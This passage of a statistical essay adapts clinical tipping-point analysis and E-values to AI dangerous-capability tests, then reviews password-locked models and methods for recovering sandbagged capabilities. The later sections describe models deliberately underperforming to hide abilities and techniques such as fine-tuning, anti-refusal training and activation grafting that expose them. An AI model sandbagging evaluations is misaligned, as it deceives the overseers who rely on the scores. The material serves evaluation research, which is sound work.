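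The method has become common in applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). PSI (2022), a society of statisticians in the drug industry, advertised a webinar on six FDA statistical reviews in which it appeared. In one application for a depression drug, the company had tried penalties of up to 8 points on a symptom scale that runs from 0 to 60. The statistical reviewer raised the penalty further, and the drug's advantage lost statistical significance at 16 points. The reviewer thought this was an unrealistically large difference between patients who dropped out and patients who continued, so the finding stood.

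An observed difference can serve as a benchmark for a tipping point. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* uses one in a simulated example (PROM stands for patient-reported outcome measure). The test tips at a penalty of about 4.7 points and the estimate at 7.2. Observed differences between patients who responded and patients who did not were equivalent to 4 to 6 points, so an unobserved difference of about the same size could tip the test but would probably not tip the estimate.

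Experts can still disagree, as they did over CodeBreaK 200, a trial that compared the lung-cancer drug sotorasib with the chemotherapy docetaxel. According to the FDA, 23 of the 174 patients assigned to docetaxel (13%) never received it, compared with 2 of the 171 assigned to sotorasib (1.2%). Patients knew which drug they would get, and most of the 23 withdrew their consent. If the patients who left were healthier than average, the docetaxel group would look worse than it should, making sotorasib look better by comparison. Pink Sheet's *US FDA In No Hurry To Withdraw Amgen’s Lumakras* reports that Amgen, which makes sotorasib, and the FDA both presented tipping-point analyses with different assumptions. Amgen argued that the benefit remained, while the FDA argued that its analyses put the results in doubt. An advisory committee voted 10 to 2 that the data on how long patients lived without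 their cancer progressing could not be reliably interpreted, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA ODAC Votes Against Sotorasib PFS Data for KRAS G12C-Mutated NSCLC* (2023). The FDA had also raised problems other than the dropouts.

Oodally, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same trial as an example in *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints*. They point out that a tipping point describes how robust a result is but does not validate any assumption about the missing data, and that it depends on how the analyst fills in the missing values. In their simulations, the increase in risk needed to tip a result differed by up to 175% between two common survival models.

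### Failed runs as missing outcomes

This method can be adapted to AI tests by treating a refusal like a patient dropping out of a trial, since the evaluators do not observe whether the model could have done the task. Software crashes and exhausted token budgets also leave this unknown. A wrong answer is less clear. It is some evidence of inability, because the model attempted the task, but a better prompt or tool might have led it to the right answer.

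Evaluators who score all these runs as failures are imputing a zero for every unobserved outcome. Trials of stop-smoking treatments have a similar rule, "missing = smoking", which counts everyone who drops out as a smoker. *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* treats this rule as one assumption within a wider class that analysts should explore. The rule stops a clinic from claiming success with people it has lost track of, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, counting missing outcomes as failures makes the model look safer.

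Suppose the 48 failures in the invented example consist of 10 refusals, 14 exhausted token budgets and 24 wrong answers. If the evaluators treat the refusals and exhausted budgets as missing, they have 36 finished runs with 12 successes, a success rate of one third. At the same rate, the model would have succeeded on 8 of the 24 missing runs, for a total of 20 out of 60. To reach 50%, it would have to succeed on 18 of the 24, or 75%. The odds of success would then be six times as high on the missing runs as on the finished ones, a delta of about 1.8 on the log-odds scale.

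Few readers will have a view on whether a delta of 1.8 is plausible. The National Research Council also describes selection models, which specify how the chance that an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself. At the tipping point for the score, the model could solve 30 tasks, and 18 of them (60%) ended in a refusal or an exhausted budget. Of the 30 tasks it could not solve, 6 (20%) did. Readers can therefore ask whether a refusal or an exhausted budget would be three times as likely on tasks within the model's ability as on tasks beyond it. This seems doubtful for exhausted budgets, because token limits mostly cut off long tasks, which tend to be harder. It is more plausible for refusals, because safety training responds to how harmful a task looks rather than how hard it is.

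Missing outcomes also make up a much larger share of the data in AI tests than in most trials. About a quarter of the patients in the antidepressant trial had missing scores, whereas 80% of the runs in the example failed. The larger the share of missing outcomes, the more they affect the overall average, so an assumption about failed runs changes the result far more than an assumption about dropouts usually would.

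### METR's failure categories as an imputation rule

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines amount to an imputation rule, although they do not use the term. They are meant to produce a score that reflects what a moderate amount of further elicitation would achieve, without requiring evaluators to do all of it. Evaluators first improve the model's training, prompts and tools on a set of development tasks. They then run the test tasks, read the failed runs and sort them into three categories.

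| Category | Meaning | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | A small fix would work on almost any set of tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or the run crashes | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a success |
| Real failure | No obvious fix, and unclear whether elicitation would help | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave as a failure after trying to fix the problem on the development tasks |
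| Trade-off | An easy fix for these tasks might cause problems on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat as spurious, or try to fix on the development tasks and leave what remains |

A run that exhausts its token budget can belong in any of the categories. If the evaluators set the wrong limit by mistake, it is a bug, which METR always counts as spurious. If the model runs out because it checks excessively, that is a trade-off. If the model misjudges how many tokens different approaches will use, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, METR counts that as a real failure. Evaluators would have to read the 14 runs to find out why each ran out of tokens.

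The guidelines rest on METR's experience rather than experiments. METR says it had not yet done a full evaluation this way, and had not confirmed that the categories are natural clusters or behave as it expects. It describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Counting every refusal as a success is a cautious choice, since the model may have refused some tasks it could not have done. If the evaluators have a version of the model that does not refuse, they can rerun those tasks on it and observe the outcome instead of assuming it.

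### The two tipping points in the example

Evaluators can find the tipping points by counting, without sorting the failures. Their test rejects a true success rate of 50% or more if the model has at most 23 successes in 60 runs (p = 4.6%). With 24 successes, the p-value is 7.8% and the test no longer rejects. The model had 12 successes, so 12 false failures would bring it to 24. The score would reach 50% with 18 false failures, which is 37.5% of the 48 failures, the same share that the worst-case formula gives.

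Twelve false failures are 25% of the 48, slightly less than the 28% found earlier by replacing the measured score with its upper confidence limit. That calculation treated the share of false failures as exactly known, but the test treats the flipped runs as part of the random sample.

With between 12 and 17 false failures, the best estimate of the reachable score is still below the threshold, but the evaluators can no longer rule out a true rate of 50% at their chosen error rate. They decided beforehand to require a significant test, so they would have to withdraw the verdict at 12 false failures. If they had only required the score to be below 50%, the verdict would stand until 18. Evaluators who report one tipping point therefore need to specify whether it refers to the test or the score.

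Suppose the evaluators now follow METR and count the 10 refusals as successes. The model then has 22 successes out of 60, or 36.7%. The p-value is 2.6%, so the verdict still holds, but 2 more false failures would make the result statistically insignificant, and 8 more would raise the score to the threshold.

These could come from the exhausted budgets, the wrong answers or both. Clinical statisticians handle a similar situation with a two-way grid. For a yes-or-no outcome, one axis is the number of missing patients in the treatment group who are assumed to have had a good outcome, and the other is the corresponding number for the control group. Each cell gives the result for that combination. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two-way analyses in the evoke and evoke+ trials to find combinations of assumptions that would change the conclusion.

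This kind of capability test has no control group, so the two axes of the grid can represent two types of failure instead. The table shows the model's score for different numbers of false failures, with all 10 refusals counted as successes.

| Exhausted budgets that are false failures | No false wrong answers | 2 false wrong answers | 4 false wrong answers | 8 false wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
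| 0 of 14 | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 of 14 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| 4 of 14 | 43.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| 8 of 14 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| 14 of 14 | 60.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |

The test still rejects only in the top left cell. If $a$ is the share of exhausted budgets that are false failures and $b$ the share of wrong answers that are, the score reaches 50% along the line

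$$14a+24b=8$$

and the test tips along the line $14a+24b=2$. If every wrong answer is genuine, 57% of the exhausted budgets must be false failures for the score to reach the threshold. If every exhausted budget is genuine, a third of the wrong answers must be false. If the two shares are equal, 21% of each is enough.

A reader with evidence about one share can solve for the other. For instance, if re-tests with a larger token budget suggested that $a$ is about 25%, then $b$ would have to be about 19% to bring the score to 50%. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* uses the same approach for causal effects, fixing all but one of the unknown quantities and finding the value of the last one at which the conclusion could change.

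The bottom row shows that the verdict can depend on how evaluators handle what METR calls trade-offs. If all 14 runs that exhausted their budgets are trade-offs and the evaluators treat them as spurious failures, the model scores 60% and the verdict fails, even if every wrong answer is genuine. If the evaluators instead try to fix the problem on the development tasks and still count the remaining failures as failures, the score stays at 36.7% and the verdict holds. The guidelines allow both choices, so two careful teams could reach opposite verdicts from the same 60 runs.

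Sorting the failures also changes which clinical trial method the analysis resembles. Flipping a chosen number of runs resembles what Oodally and colleagues call an ad hoc approach, in which the analyst selects some patients who dropped out and assigns them a better or worse outcome. They warn that such methods rest on heuristic arguments and may not lead to reasonable inferences, although regulators and companies use them because they are simple. This warning matters more for the test than for the score, because adding successes to the score is only arithmetic, while the p-value is calculated as if the assumed successes had been observed.

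### Repeated runs and failures with a common cause

The calculation so far assumes 60 separate tasks. If the evaluators instead ran 12 tasks five times each, and results within a task had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 3 times as large, by the same formula that gave 1.9 for prompts from a shared template. The 60 runs would then carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. A score of 20% is equivalent to 4 successes in 20, and the test stops rejecting at 6, which is equivalent to 18 successes in 60. Roughly 6 false failures would therefore tip the test, instead of 12. It would still take 18 false failures to tip the score.

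Repeated runs can also show that some failures are false. If the attacker can try many times and recognise a correct result, a task the model solves once in five attempts is within the attacker's reach. However, METR lists very uneven results on one task as a warning sign, because they can come from occasional crashes, ambiguous instructions, poor elicitation or lucky guesses.

Several failures may also share a cause, so that one fix turns all of them into successes. In the example with the refusals counted as successes, 8 of the 14 runs that exhausted their budgets would have to be false failures to tip the score. If a larger budget had an independent 30% chance of rescuing each run, the chance of rescuing 8 or more would be about 3%. If instead a single bad setting caused all 14 failures, and correcting it had a 30% chance of rescuing all of them together, the chance of tipping the score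 would be 30%, although the expected number of false failures is 4.2 in both cases.

It would help if evaluators reported the tipping point together with the causes of failure and how many runs each one affected. If the 24 wrong answers had 24 unrelated causes, an attacker would need eight separate improvements to raise the score to 50% by correcting those answers. A single improvement might be enough to reach 50% through the runs that exhausted their budgets.

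### Choosing categories after seeing the results

Whoever sorts the failures into real and spurious usually knows the score by then, so the sorting can be biased. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to classify doubtful failures as real, while a critic of the developer has a reason to call them spurious. With the refusals counted as successes, relabelling two of the 24 wrong answers as spurious would be enough to change the test's result.

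Trial statisticians answer this kind of objection by specifying the analysis in advance. CAMIS advises agreeing on the acceptable range of delta before the analysis begins. Before running the tasks in a capability test, evaluators could write down the categories, how they will treat trade-offs, and which values of $a$ and $b$ they consider plausible. They could also ask people who do not know how many successes would overturn the verdict to sort the failed runs.

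METR's guidelines include some of these protections. While still working on the development tasks, evaluators decide which trade-offs and real failures to patch. They summarize why each failed run failed, and a third party can check the transcripts. They must not use their discretion over excluding or rerunning tasks to lower the total score.

However, advance rules cannot anticipate every way a run may fail. Under METR's guidelines, a trade-off that first appears on the test tasks may still count as a failure, which makes a below-threshold verdict more likely. Evaluators could decide beforehand to calculate the score twice, once with such runs as failures and once with them as successes. They could also report the counts for the unsorted failures, 12 for the test and 18 for the score, which do not depend on how anyone classifies the runs.

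## E-values: how strong an untried elicitation technique would have to be

Counting false failures shows how large an elicitation gap would overturn a verdict, but not what might cause the gap. People who doubt an evaluation often have a cause in mind, such as the evaluators not giving the model a debugger, or not letting it make ten attempts and submit the best one. Epidemiologists hear similar doubts when someone suggests that an unrecorded habit or gene explains their findings, and they can calculate how strong its effect would have to be to explain them.

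### Cornfield's argument about smoking

In the 1950s, several studies found far more lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers. In one of them, Hammond and Horn estimated the smokers' risk at 10.73 times that of non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, in which case smoking itself could be harmless. Epidemiologists call such a factor a confounder.

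In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out what this would require. If only the gene raised the risk, it would have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to give smokers 10.73 times the risk. If 5% of non-smokers carried the gene, at least 54% of smokers would have to carry it. If 10% of non-smokers did, the gene could not explain the finding even if every smoker had it. The gene would also have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least 10.73. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a history of the subject, quotes a version of this argument that includes the statement "no such agent has been found or suggested".

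### The bounding factor and the E-value

A gene that only just met both of these conditions would still be too weak. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combine the two conditions in one formula. Let $R_1$ be how many times more common the confounder is among exposed people (here, smokers), and $R_2$ the factor by which it multiplies the risk. The most by which it can inflate the observed risk ratio is the bounding factor

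$$B=\frac{R_1\times R_2}{R_1+R_2-1}$$

If both ratios are 10.73, $B$ is 5.63. Dividing 10.73 by 5.63 leaves 1.91, so smoking would still nearly double the risk.

The simplest case, a single yes-or-no confounder, shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that the exposure has no effect, and that a share $f_1$ of exposed people and $f_0$ of unexposed people have the confounder. The observed risk ratio is then

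$$\frac{1+(R_2-1)f_1}{1+(R_2-1)f_0}$$

For a fixed $R_1=f_1/f_0$, this ratio rises as the confounder becomes more common in both groups, until every exposed person has it. At that point $f_1=1$ and $f_0=1/R_1$, so the ratio equals $B$. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the same limit holds for any number of confounders of any type, if $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the largest ratios between any of their categories.

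VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduce the two ratios to a single number. The E-value is the minimum strength, as a risk ratio, that an unmeasured factor needs in both of its associations to account for a result. To find it for an observed ratio $R$, set $R_1$ and $R_2$ both equal to $E$, and $B$ equal to $R$:

$$\frac{E^2}{2E-1}=R$$

This rearranges to $E^2-2RE+R=0$, and the larger solution is

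$$E=R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

A confounder with one ratio below $E$ can still explain the result, but only if its other ratio is above $E$.

In one of their examples, a Brazilian study found that infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as infants fed only breast milk (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 8.7). The researchers adjusted for income and education but not for smoking. If 40% of the mothers who did not breastfeed smoked, compared with 20% of those who did, $R_1$ would be 2. If smoking also quadrupled the infants' risk, $B$ would be 1.6, and the true ratio would still be at least 2.4. For a confounder to explain the whole ratio of 3.9, both associations would have to be about 7.3, which is the E-value. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, which is 3.0 here.

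### Applying the E-value to elicitation

In an adaptation to AI tests, the confounder becomes an elicitation technique that real actors use more often than the evaluators did. $R_1$ is how many times more often they use it, and $R_2$ is the factor by which it multiplies the model's success rate. Medical researchers usually ask what would reduce a ratio to 1, but VanderWeele and Ding's method works for any target value. A below-threshold verdict requires asking what would raise the measured score to the threshold. In the invented example, the model solved 12 of 60 tasks (20%) and the threshold is 50%, so $R$ is 2.5 and the E-value is

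$$2.5+\sqrt{2.5\times1.5}=4.4$$

Using the upper confidence limit of 30.4% instead of the score, $R$ is 1.64 and the E-value is about 2.7.

An E-value of 4.4 corresponds to a scenario in which the attacker uses the technique on every run and the evaluators happened to use it on 22.5% of theirs. The model succeeds on 50% of runs with the technique and 11.3% without it, so the evaluators measure an average of 20%. The table shows other combinations that would produce a measured score of 20% and a reachable score of 50%.

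| Share of the evaluators' runs that used the technique | $R_1$ | $R_2$ needed | Success rate without the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 3 | 10 | 5% |
| 22.5% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 11.3% |
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 16.7% |
| 1.7% (one run in 60) | 60 | 2.57 | 19.5% |
| None | No limit | 2.5 | 20% |

If the evaluators used the technique on more than 40% of their runs, it cannot overturn the verdict. With a success rate of 50%, those runs alone would have produced a score above 20%, even if the model had failed every other run. This is Cornfield's argument applied to runs instead of smokers. It assumes that the evaluators used the technique on tasks of typical difficulty. If they saved it for the hardest tasks, its success rate across all tasks may be higher than it was in those runs.

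### Techniques that the evaluators never tried

Most doubts about elicitation belong in the bottom row of the table. If the evaluators never gave the model a debugger, $R_1$ has no upper limit, and as $R_1$ grows, $B$ approaches $R_2$. A debugger that multiplied the success rate by 2.5 would therefore be enough to overturn the verdict. Ding and VanderWeele derive Cornfield's conditions the same way, by letting one of the two ratios go to infinity.

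A report that gave only the E-value of 4.4 would overstate how robust its verdict is. Suppose a reader knows that debuggers have tripled success rates in similar tests. Since 3 is less than 4.4, the reader may conclude that a debugger is too weak to matter, although tripling 20% gives 60%. The formula is correct, but an E-value of 4.4 excludes only techniques for which both ratios are below 4.4. Evidence about a technique usually concerns its effect on success, $R_2$, which for an untried technique should be compared with 2.5. Allowing for sampling error lowers the E-value to 2.7 and the comparison value for $R_2$ to 1.64.

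The E-value suits a factor that is present in some of the evaluators' runs without their knowledge. Deliberate techniques are rarely like this, because evaluators know which runs used them. If 22.5% of the runs had a debugger, for example, evaluators could compare the success rates of 50% with it and 11.3% without it, and would probably notice the difference. However, a model may sometimes check its own work unprompted, and an attacker could tell it to do so every time. In trials where people work with a model's help, a few participants may already be skilled at prompting, while every serious attacker would be. An E-value would be informative in both cases if nobody had recorded the self-checking or the skill.

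### Under-elicitation as measurement error

Treating an untried technique as a confounder has a more basic problem. The gene that Fisher proposed would have caused real cancers, whereas leaving out a debugger changes only how many tasks the evaluators record the model solving, not how many it could solve with one. Epidemiologists would call this measurement error in the outcome, or differential measurement error if it affects the groups under comparison differently.

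VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, work out how large such an error must be to explain an observed ratio. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the probabilities that the test detects a true case in each of the two groups, and $f_1$ and $f_0$ now the probabilities that it records a case where there is none. If the exposure does not lower the risk, then

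$$\text{true ratio}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{observed ratio}}{\max(s_1/s_0,\ f_1/f_0)}$$

For measurement error to explain the whole observed ratio, $s_1/s_0$ or $f_1/f_0$ must be at least as large as that ratio.

Suppose the invented example includes a reference model that can solve exactly half the tasks and has been fully elicited, so it scores 50%. The tested model scores 20%, so the observed ratio is 2.5. The calculation assumes no false positives, so only $s_1/s_0$ matters. The two models could be equally capable only if the test was at least 2.5 times as sensitive for the reference model as for the tested model. Since the test detected everything the reference model could do, it would then have detected at most 40% of what the tested model could do. The 40% figure is the recovery share at the tipping point.

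The measurement-error calculation therefore gives the same ratio as the calculation for a technique that the evaluators never tried, without assuming anything about how often they used it. VanderWeele and Li point out that this requirement is much lower than the E-value. An observed risk ratio of 1.1 has an E-value of 1.43, but a measurement error of 1.1 is enough to explain it. They suggest that differential measurement error, where present, may often threaten a finding more than confounding does.

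The main example is a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, in which women with little social support during pregnancy had 1.51 times the odds of depression, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 2.22. The women reported their support at the same time as their depression, so depression may have changed their answers about support. If the errors meet some further conditions, depression would have to change the odds of a given answer by a factor of 1.51 to explain the whole finding. A factor of 1.03 would be enough for the confidence interval to include no effect.

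Whether an error is differential also matters in AI testing, and that depends on where the threshold came from. Suppose a developer set the threshold at 50% because a reference model it considers dangerous scored 50% on the same test with the same scaffold, and the tested model scored 20%. If the scaffold recovers 70% of what either model can do, their reachable scores are about 71% and 29%, and the ratio between them is still 2.5. A missing tool that would raise both scores by the same factor does not affect this comparison. The verdict could be wrong if something lowered only the tested model's score, such as sandbagging, or if the developer designed the scaffold around the reference model.

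This reasoning works only if reaching the threshold means matching the reference model when both are elicited equally well. If attackers could already do serious harm with the reference model without the missing tool, a weaker model that catches up by using the tool is dangerous too. If the threshold comes from a judgement about what an attacker needs, as in the invented example, every kind of under-elicitation counts.

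### The limit of 100%

Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so a model that scores 20% without a technique can improve by a factor of at most 5. A technique that multiplied another model's score by six, from 3% to 18%, cannot multiply this model's score by six. Evaluators who apply ratios from weaker models should check that the predicted score does not exceed 100%.

The limit makes the E-value even more misleading at high scores. Suppose a model scores 60% against a threshold of 90%. An untried technique would have to multiply the model's success rate by 1.5 to reach the threshold, and no technique could multiply it by more than 1.67. The E-value is 2.4. A reader who compared only $R_2$ with the E-value would wrongly conclude that no untried technique could overturn the verdict, when one that raised the score to 90% would do so.

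The limit also determines how widely a technique must apply. A debugger, for example, might help with only some tasks. If the model solves 20% of both kinds of task without a debugger and all of the helpful kind with one, the helpful kind must make up at least 37.5% of the test for the total to reach 50%. This equals the share of false failures at the tipping point, because a technique can at most turn every failure in a group of tasks into a success.

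When the score is zero, the E-value is more realistic if calculated from the upper confidence limit, because the score itself gives an infinite E-value, which would make the verdict look impossible to overturn. For 30 failures in 30 tasks and a threshold of 10%, the E-value from that limit is only 1.3, and for an untried technique the relevant ratio is 1.05.

The E-value also depends on whether evaluators count successes or failures. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, says that this type of analysis works best for yes-or-no outcomes measured as risk ratios, but each such outcome has two risk ratios. In the invented example, the success rate would have to rise from 20% to 50%, a ratio of 2.5, which means the failure rate would have to fall from 80% to 50%, a ratio of 1.6. The E-value is 4.4 for successes and 2.6 for failures, although the verdict is the same. Researchers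 have an obvious reason to count the outcome that is rare, as deaths are in most medical studies, but a score of 20% gives less reason to prefer one count over the other.

### The dispute over E-values in medicine

Medical researchers took up the E-value quickly. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that had reported a total of 516 E-values for their own data by the end of 2018. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings. The size of the E-value seems to have had little effect on these conclusions. The median was 1.82 where authors thought confounding was unlikely to affect their results, and 1.88 where they thought it was likely.

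Ioannidis, Tan and Blum had already criticised the measure in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (2019). They worried that an automatic calculation might give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. They also argued that a high E-value may offer little assurance, because dozens of weak confounders could together have a strong effect. They recommended established methods of sensitivity analysis with carefully chosen assumptions, and a thorough discussion of which confounders might exist in the field.

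Sander Greenland made nearly the opposite complaint in 2020, that a low E-value can make a sound study look weak. Unmeasured factors are often correlated with factors the researchers did control for, such as age and sex, so adjusting for those may already have removed most of the bias. He also objected that the E-value is only a transformation of the observed ratio and uses no information about actual confounders.

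Both complaints can be right about the same study. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, showed this with data on 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They examined whether patients who took anti-inflammatory painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis later. The records covered 14 possible confounders, including age, income-related occupation and type of cancer. They assumed there were no others, so that adjusting for all 14 gave the true risk ratio of 1.15. They could then leave some out and see how much the risk ratio changed.

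With no adjustment, the ratio was 1.24, only about 8% too high, and its E-value was 1.79. The actual values of $R_1$ and $R_2$ were 9.93 and 261, so a researcher who thought that no confounder could be stronger than 1.79 would have been badly wrong. But a researcher who knew both values and applied the bounding factor would have concluded only that the true ratio was at least 0.13, even though the bias was small. Adjusting for the five most influential confounders reduced the bias to below 1%, yet the lower bound was still 0.70. It rose above 1 only once the analysis adjusted for 11 of the 14 confounders.

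The two ratios were so large because they compared the most extreme combinations of characteristics. Patients with the worst combination had 261 times the risk of those with the best. Very few patients had either combination, but the bounding factor doesn't account for how rare they were.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, agree that even a large E-value provides little evidence if a study leaves out several important confounders. They think researchers with three or four known, important and unmeasured confounders probably have the wrong data for their question. They consider the E-value most useful when there is one known unmeasured confounder, or when researchers have adjusted for all the known ones and worry about an unknown one. Sjölander and Greenland agree in principle but doubt that many studies fit either case.

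VanderWeele and Mathur also blame poor reporting. In the survey by Blum and colleagues, 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval, and only 34 named a specific confounder that they had not accounted for. Papers without E-values were often no better, and 52 of the 69 in a comparison group did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. VanderWeele and Mathur recommend also reporting an E-value for the confidence interval, naming the likely confounders, and comparing the E-value with the measured effects of known factors.

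Researchers also disagree about whether E-values should have a cut-off. Blum and colleagues complained that there is no clear E-value above which a study is safe from confounding. Kaufman (2020) responded that there should not be one, and VanderWeele and Ding deliberately did not propose one. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, nonetheless treats E-values above 1.25 as generally indicating a causal effect. An E-value of 1.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of only 1.04. By that standard, a below-threshold finding would count as robust for a model that scored 48% against a threshold of 50%.

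### Which criticisms apply to AI tests

The argument about many weak confounders applies here too, because an attacker can combine techniques that each have a modest effect. If a better prompt multiplied the success rate by 1.3, a larger token budget by 1.4 and a debugger by another 1.4, a score of 20% would rise to 51%. The combined effect may be smaller, since two techniques may fix failures on the same tasks. Still, evaluators should compare the ratio of 2.5 with the combined effect of everything the attacker could add, not with the effect of the best single technique they left out.

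Greenland's complaint partly applies here, because elicitation techniques overlap as confounders do. If the evaluators already gave the model ten attempts at each task, a scaffold that retries failed steps will add less than it did in a test with one attempt. $R_2$ is the improvement beyond what the evaluators already did, so an estimate of it from a test with weaker elicitation may be too high.

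The finding from the Swedish data mostly does not apply to elicitation. Extreme combinations had little effect there because few patients had them, and patients cannot choose their age or type of cancer. An attacker who finds a combination of prompts, tools and budget that works can choose to use it every time. The bounding factor assumes that every exposed person has the confounder, which is unlikely among patients but a reasonable assumption for competent attackers.

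Critics also question whether unknown confounders deserve so much worry. Poole (2020), in *Continuing the E-value’s post-publication peer review*, asks how often an unsuspected confounder has turned out to explain an association that researchers took seriously, and implies that this is rare. AI evaluators have more reason to worry about unknown elicitation techniques, because people keep developing new ones for models already in use.

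The worry about automatic calculation is at least as serious for AI developers as for medical researchers. A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the verdict, and 4.4 sounds more reassuring than 2.5. VanderWeele and Mathur's guidelines would help if evaluators adapted them. A report on the invented example could list the techniques the evaluators did not try, and state that together they would have to multiply the success rate by 2.5 to reach the threshold, or by 1.64 once sampling error is included. It could also state how much each technique they did use had raised the score. If adding a web browser had doubled it, a reader would have good reason to doubt that all the untried techniques together would raise it by less than a factor of 2.5.

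## Controlled experiments: how much of a known hidden capability evaluators recover

Evaluators of a real model can calculate that untried techniques would have to multiply its score by 2.5 to overturn the verdict, but they don't know how close the score already is to the model's limit. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose full ability they know. They hide part of that ability, try to recover it as an outside evaluator would, and compare the result with the full score. Only this design lets them directly observe the recovery share, which is the measured score divided by the reachable score. In the invented example, the verdict changes at a recovery share of 40%, so it would stand if the evaluators used a method that reliably recovers more than that.

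### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design. A password-locked model performs at full strength when its prompt contains a particular password, and about as well as a much weaker model when it doesn't. The researchers measure the full score with the password, then test elicitation methods without it.

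Here, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and the ability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and explanations of bugs in code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a worked solution. Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. On bug explanations, however, training on reference explanations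 left scores far below those reached with the password.

### Two ways to state a recovery

Later experiments often report the share of the hidden gap that a method closes, which is different from the recovery share. Suppose a model scores 20% when locked and 60% with the password, and a method raises the locked score to 40%. The method has closed half the gap, but the recovery share is 40 divided by 60, or 67%. If $v$ is the locked score as a fraction of the full score, and $g$ is the share of the gap that the method closes, then

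$$\text{recovery share}=v+(1-v)g$$

The experimenters largely determine $v$ when they choose how weak the locked model should look. Because $v$ doesn't depend on the elicitation method, $g$ is the fairer measure of the method. The recovery share is never lower than $g$ unless the method overshoots the full score. If a method closed more than 40% of the gap and worked equally well at every value of $v$, the verdict in the invented example would therefore have held however much capability was hidden.

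### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on models that were password-locked in the usual way and on models the researchers built to resist elicitation better. The tasks were open-ended programming problems and multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

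The prompting methods included few-shot prompting, which shows the model some solved examples, and prefilling, which supplies the first words of the model's answer. Both worked reasonably well on the multiple-choice questions, and combining techniques helped. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, did not work. On the programming problems, only fine-tuning unlocked the resistant models. The fine-tuning included anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend that evaluators fine-tune whenever they can.

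Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, dispute the result for steering. Steering usually adds a fixed amount to the model's internal activity along some direction. Their method, reference-grafting, instead sets the activity along that direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly. On the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it closed 99% of the gap for one version of Mistral-7B, 94% for another, and 44% for Gemma-2-9B. All three figures are above 40%, Gemma's by only four percentage points.

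On eleven password-locked models built for the study, grafting closed 94% to 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning. A simpler edit, which set the same activity to zero, closed only 26% on one model and 34% on another. The test used school science questions, on which a locked model scored about as well as guessing. If guessing gives 25% and the full score is close to 100%, closing 26% of the gap gives a recovery share of about 45%. On tasks that a model cannot guess, the recovery share would be 26%, and the finding that the model is below the threshold would not hold.

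Le and colleagues also found that recovery can be abrupt. As they moved one model's internal activity from its locked value towards its honest value, accuracy stayed low for roughly the first half of the distance and then rose steeply. An evaluator who applied the same method too weakly would have seen almost no improvement, and might have concluded that the model had no hidden capability.

Grafting requires examples of the model answering honestly. Two to five pairs of honest and dishonest runs are enough, but evaluators of a real model may not know which runs are honest. The right direction also depends on how the model came to underperform, so one found for a model told to fail does not work on a model trained to fail. On programming tasks, grafting worked on three models specialised in code and less well on a general one, but none of the fixed edits restored models of the resistant type.

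Le and colleagues also take up an argument by Che and colleagues (2025) that evaluations which tamper with a model's weights or internal activity give a more conservative estimate of its abilities than prompts alone. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests a different internal edit on Hofstätter and colleagues' models and describes fine-tuning as a strong approach and the most widely adopted one.

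### The UK auditing games

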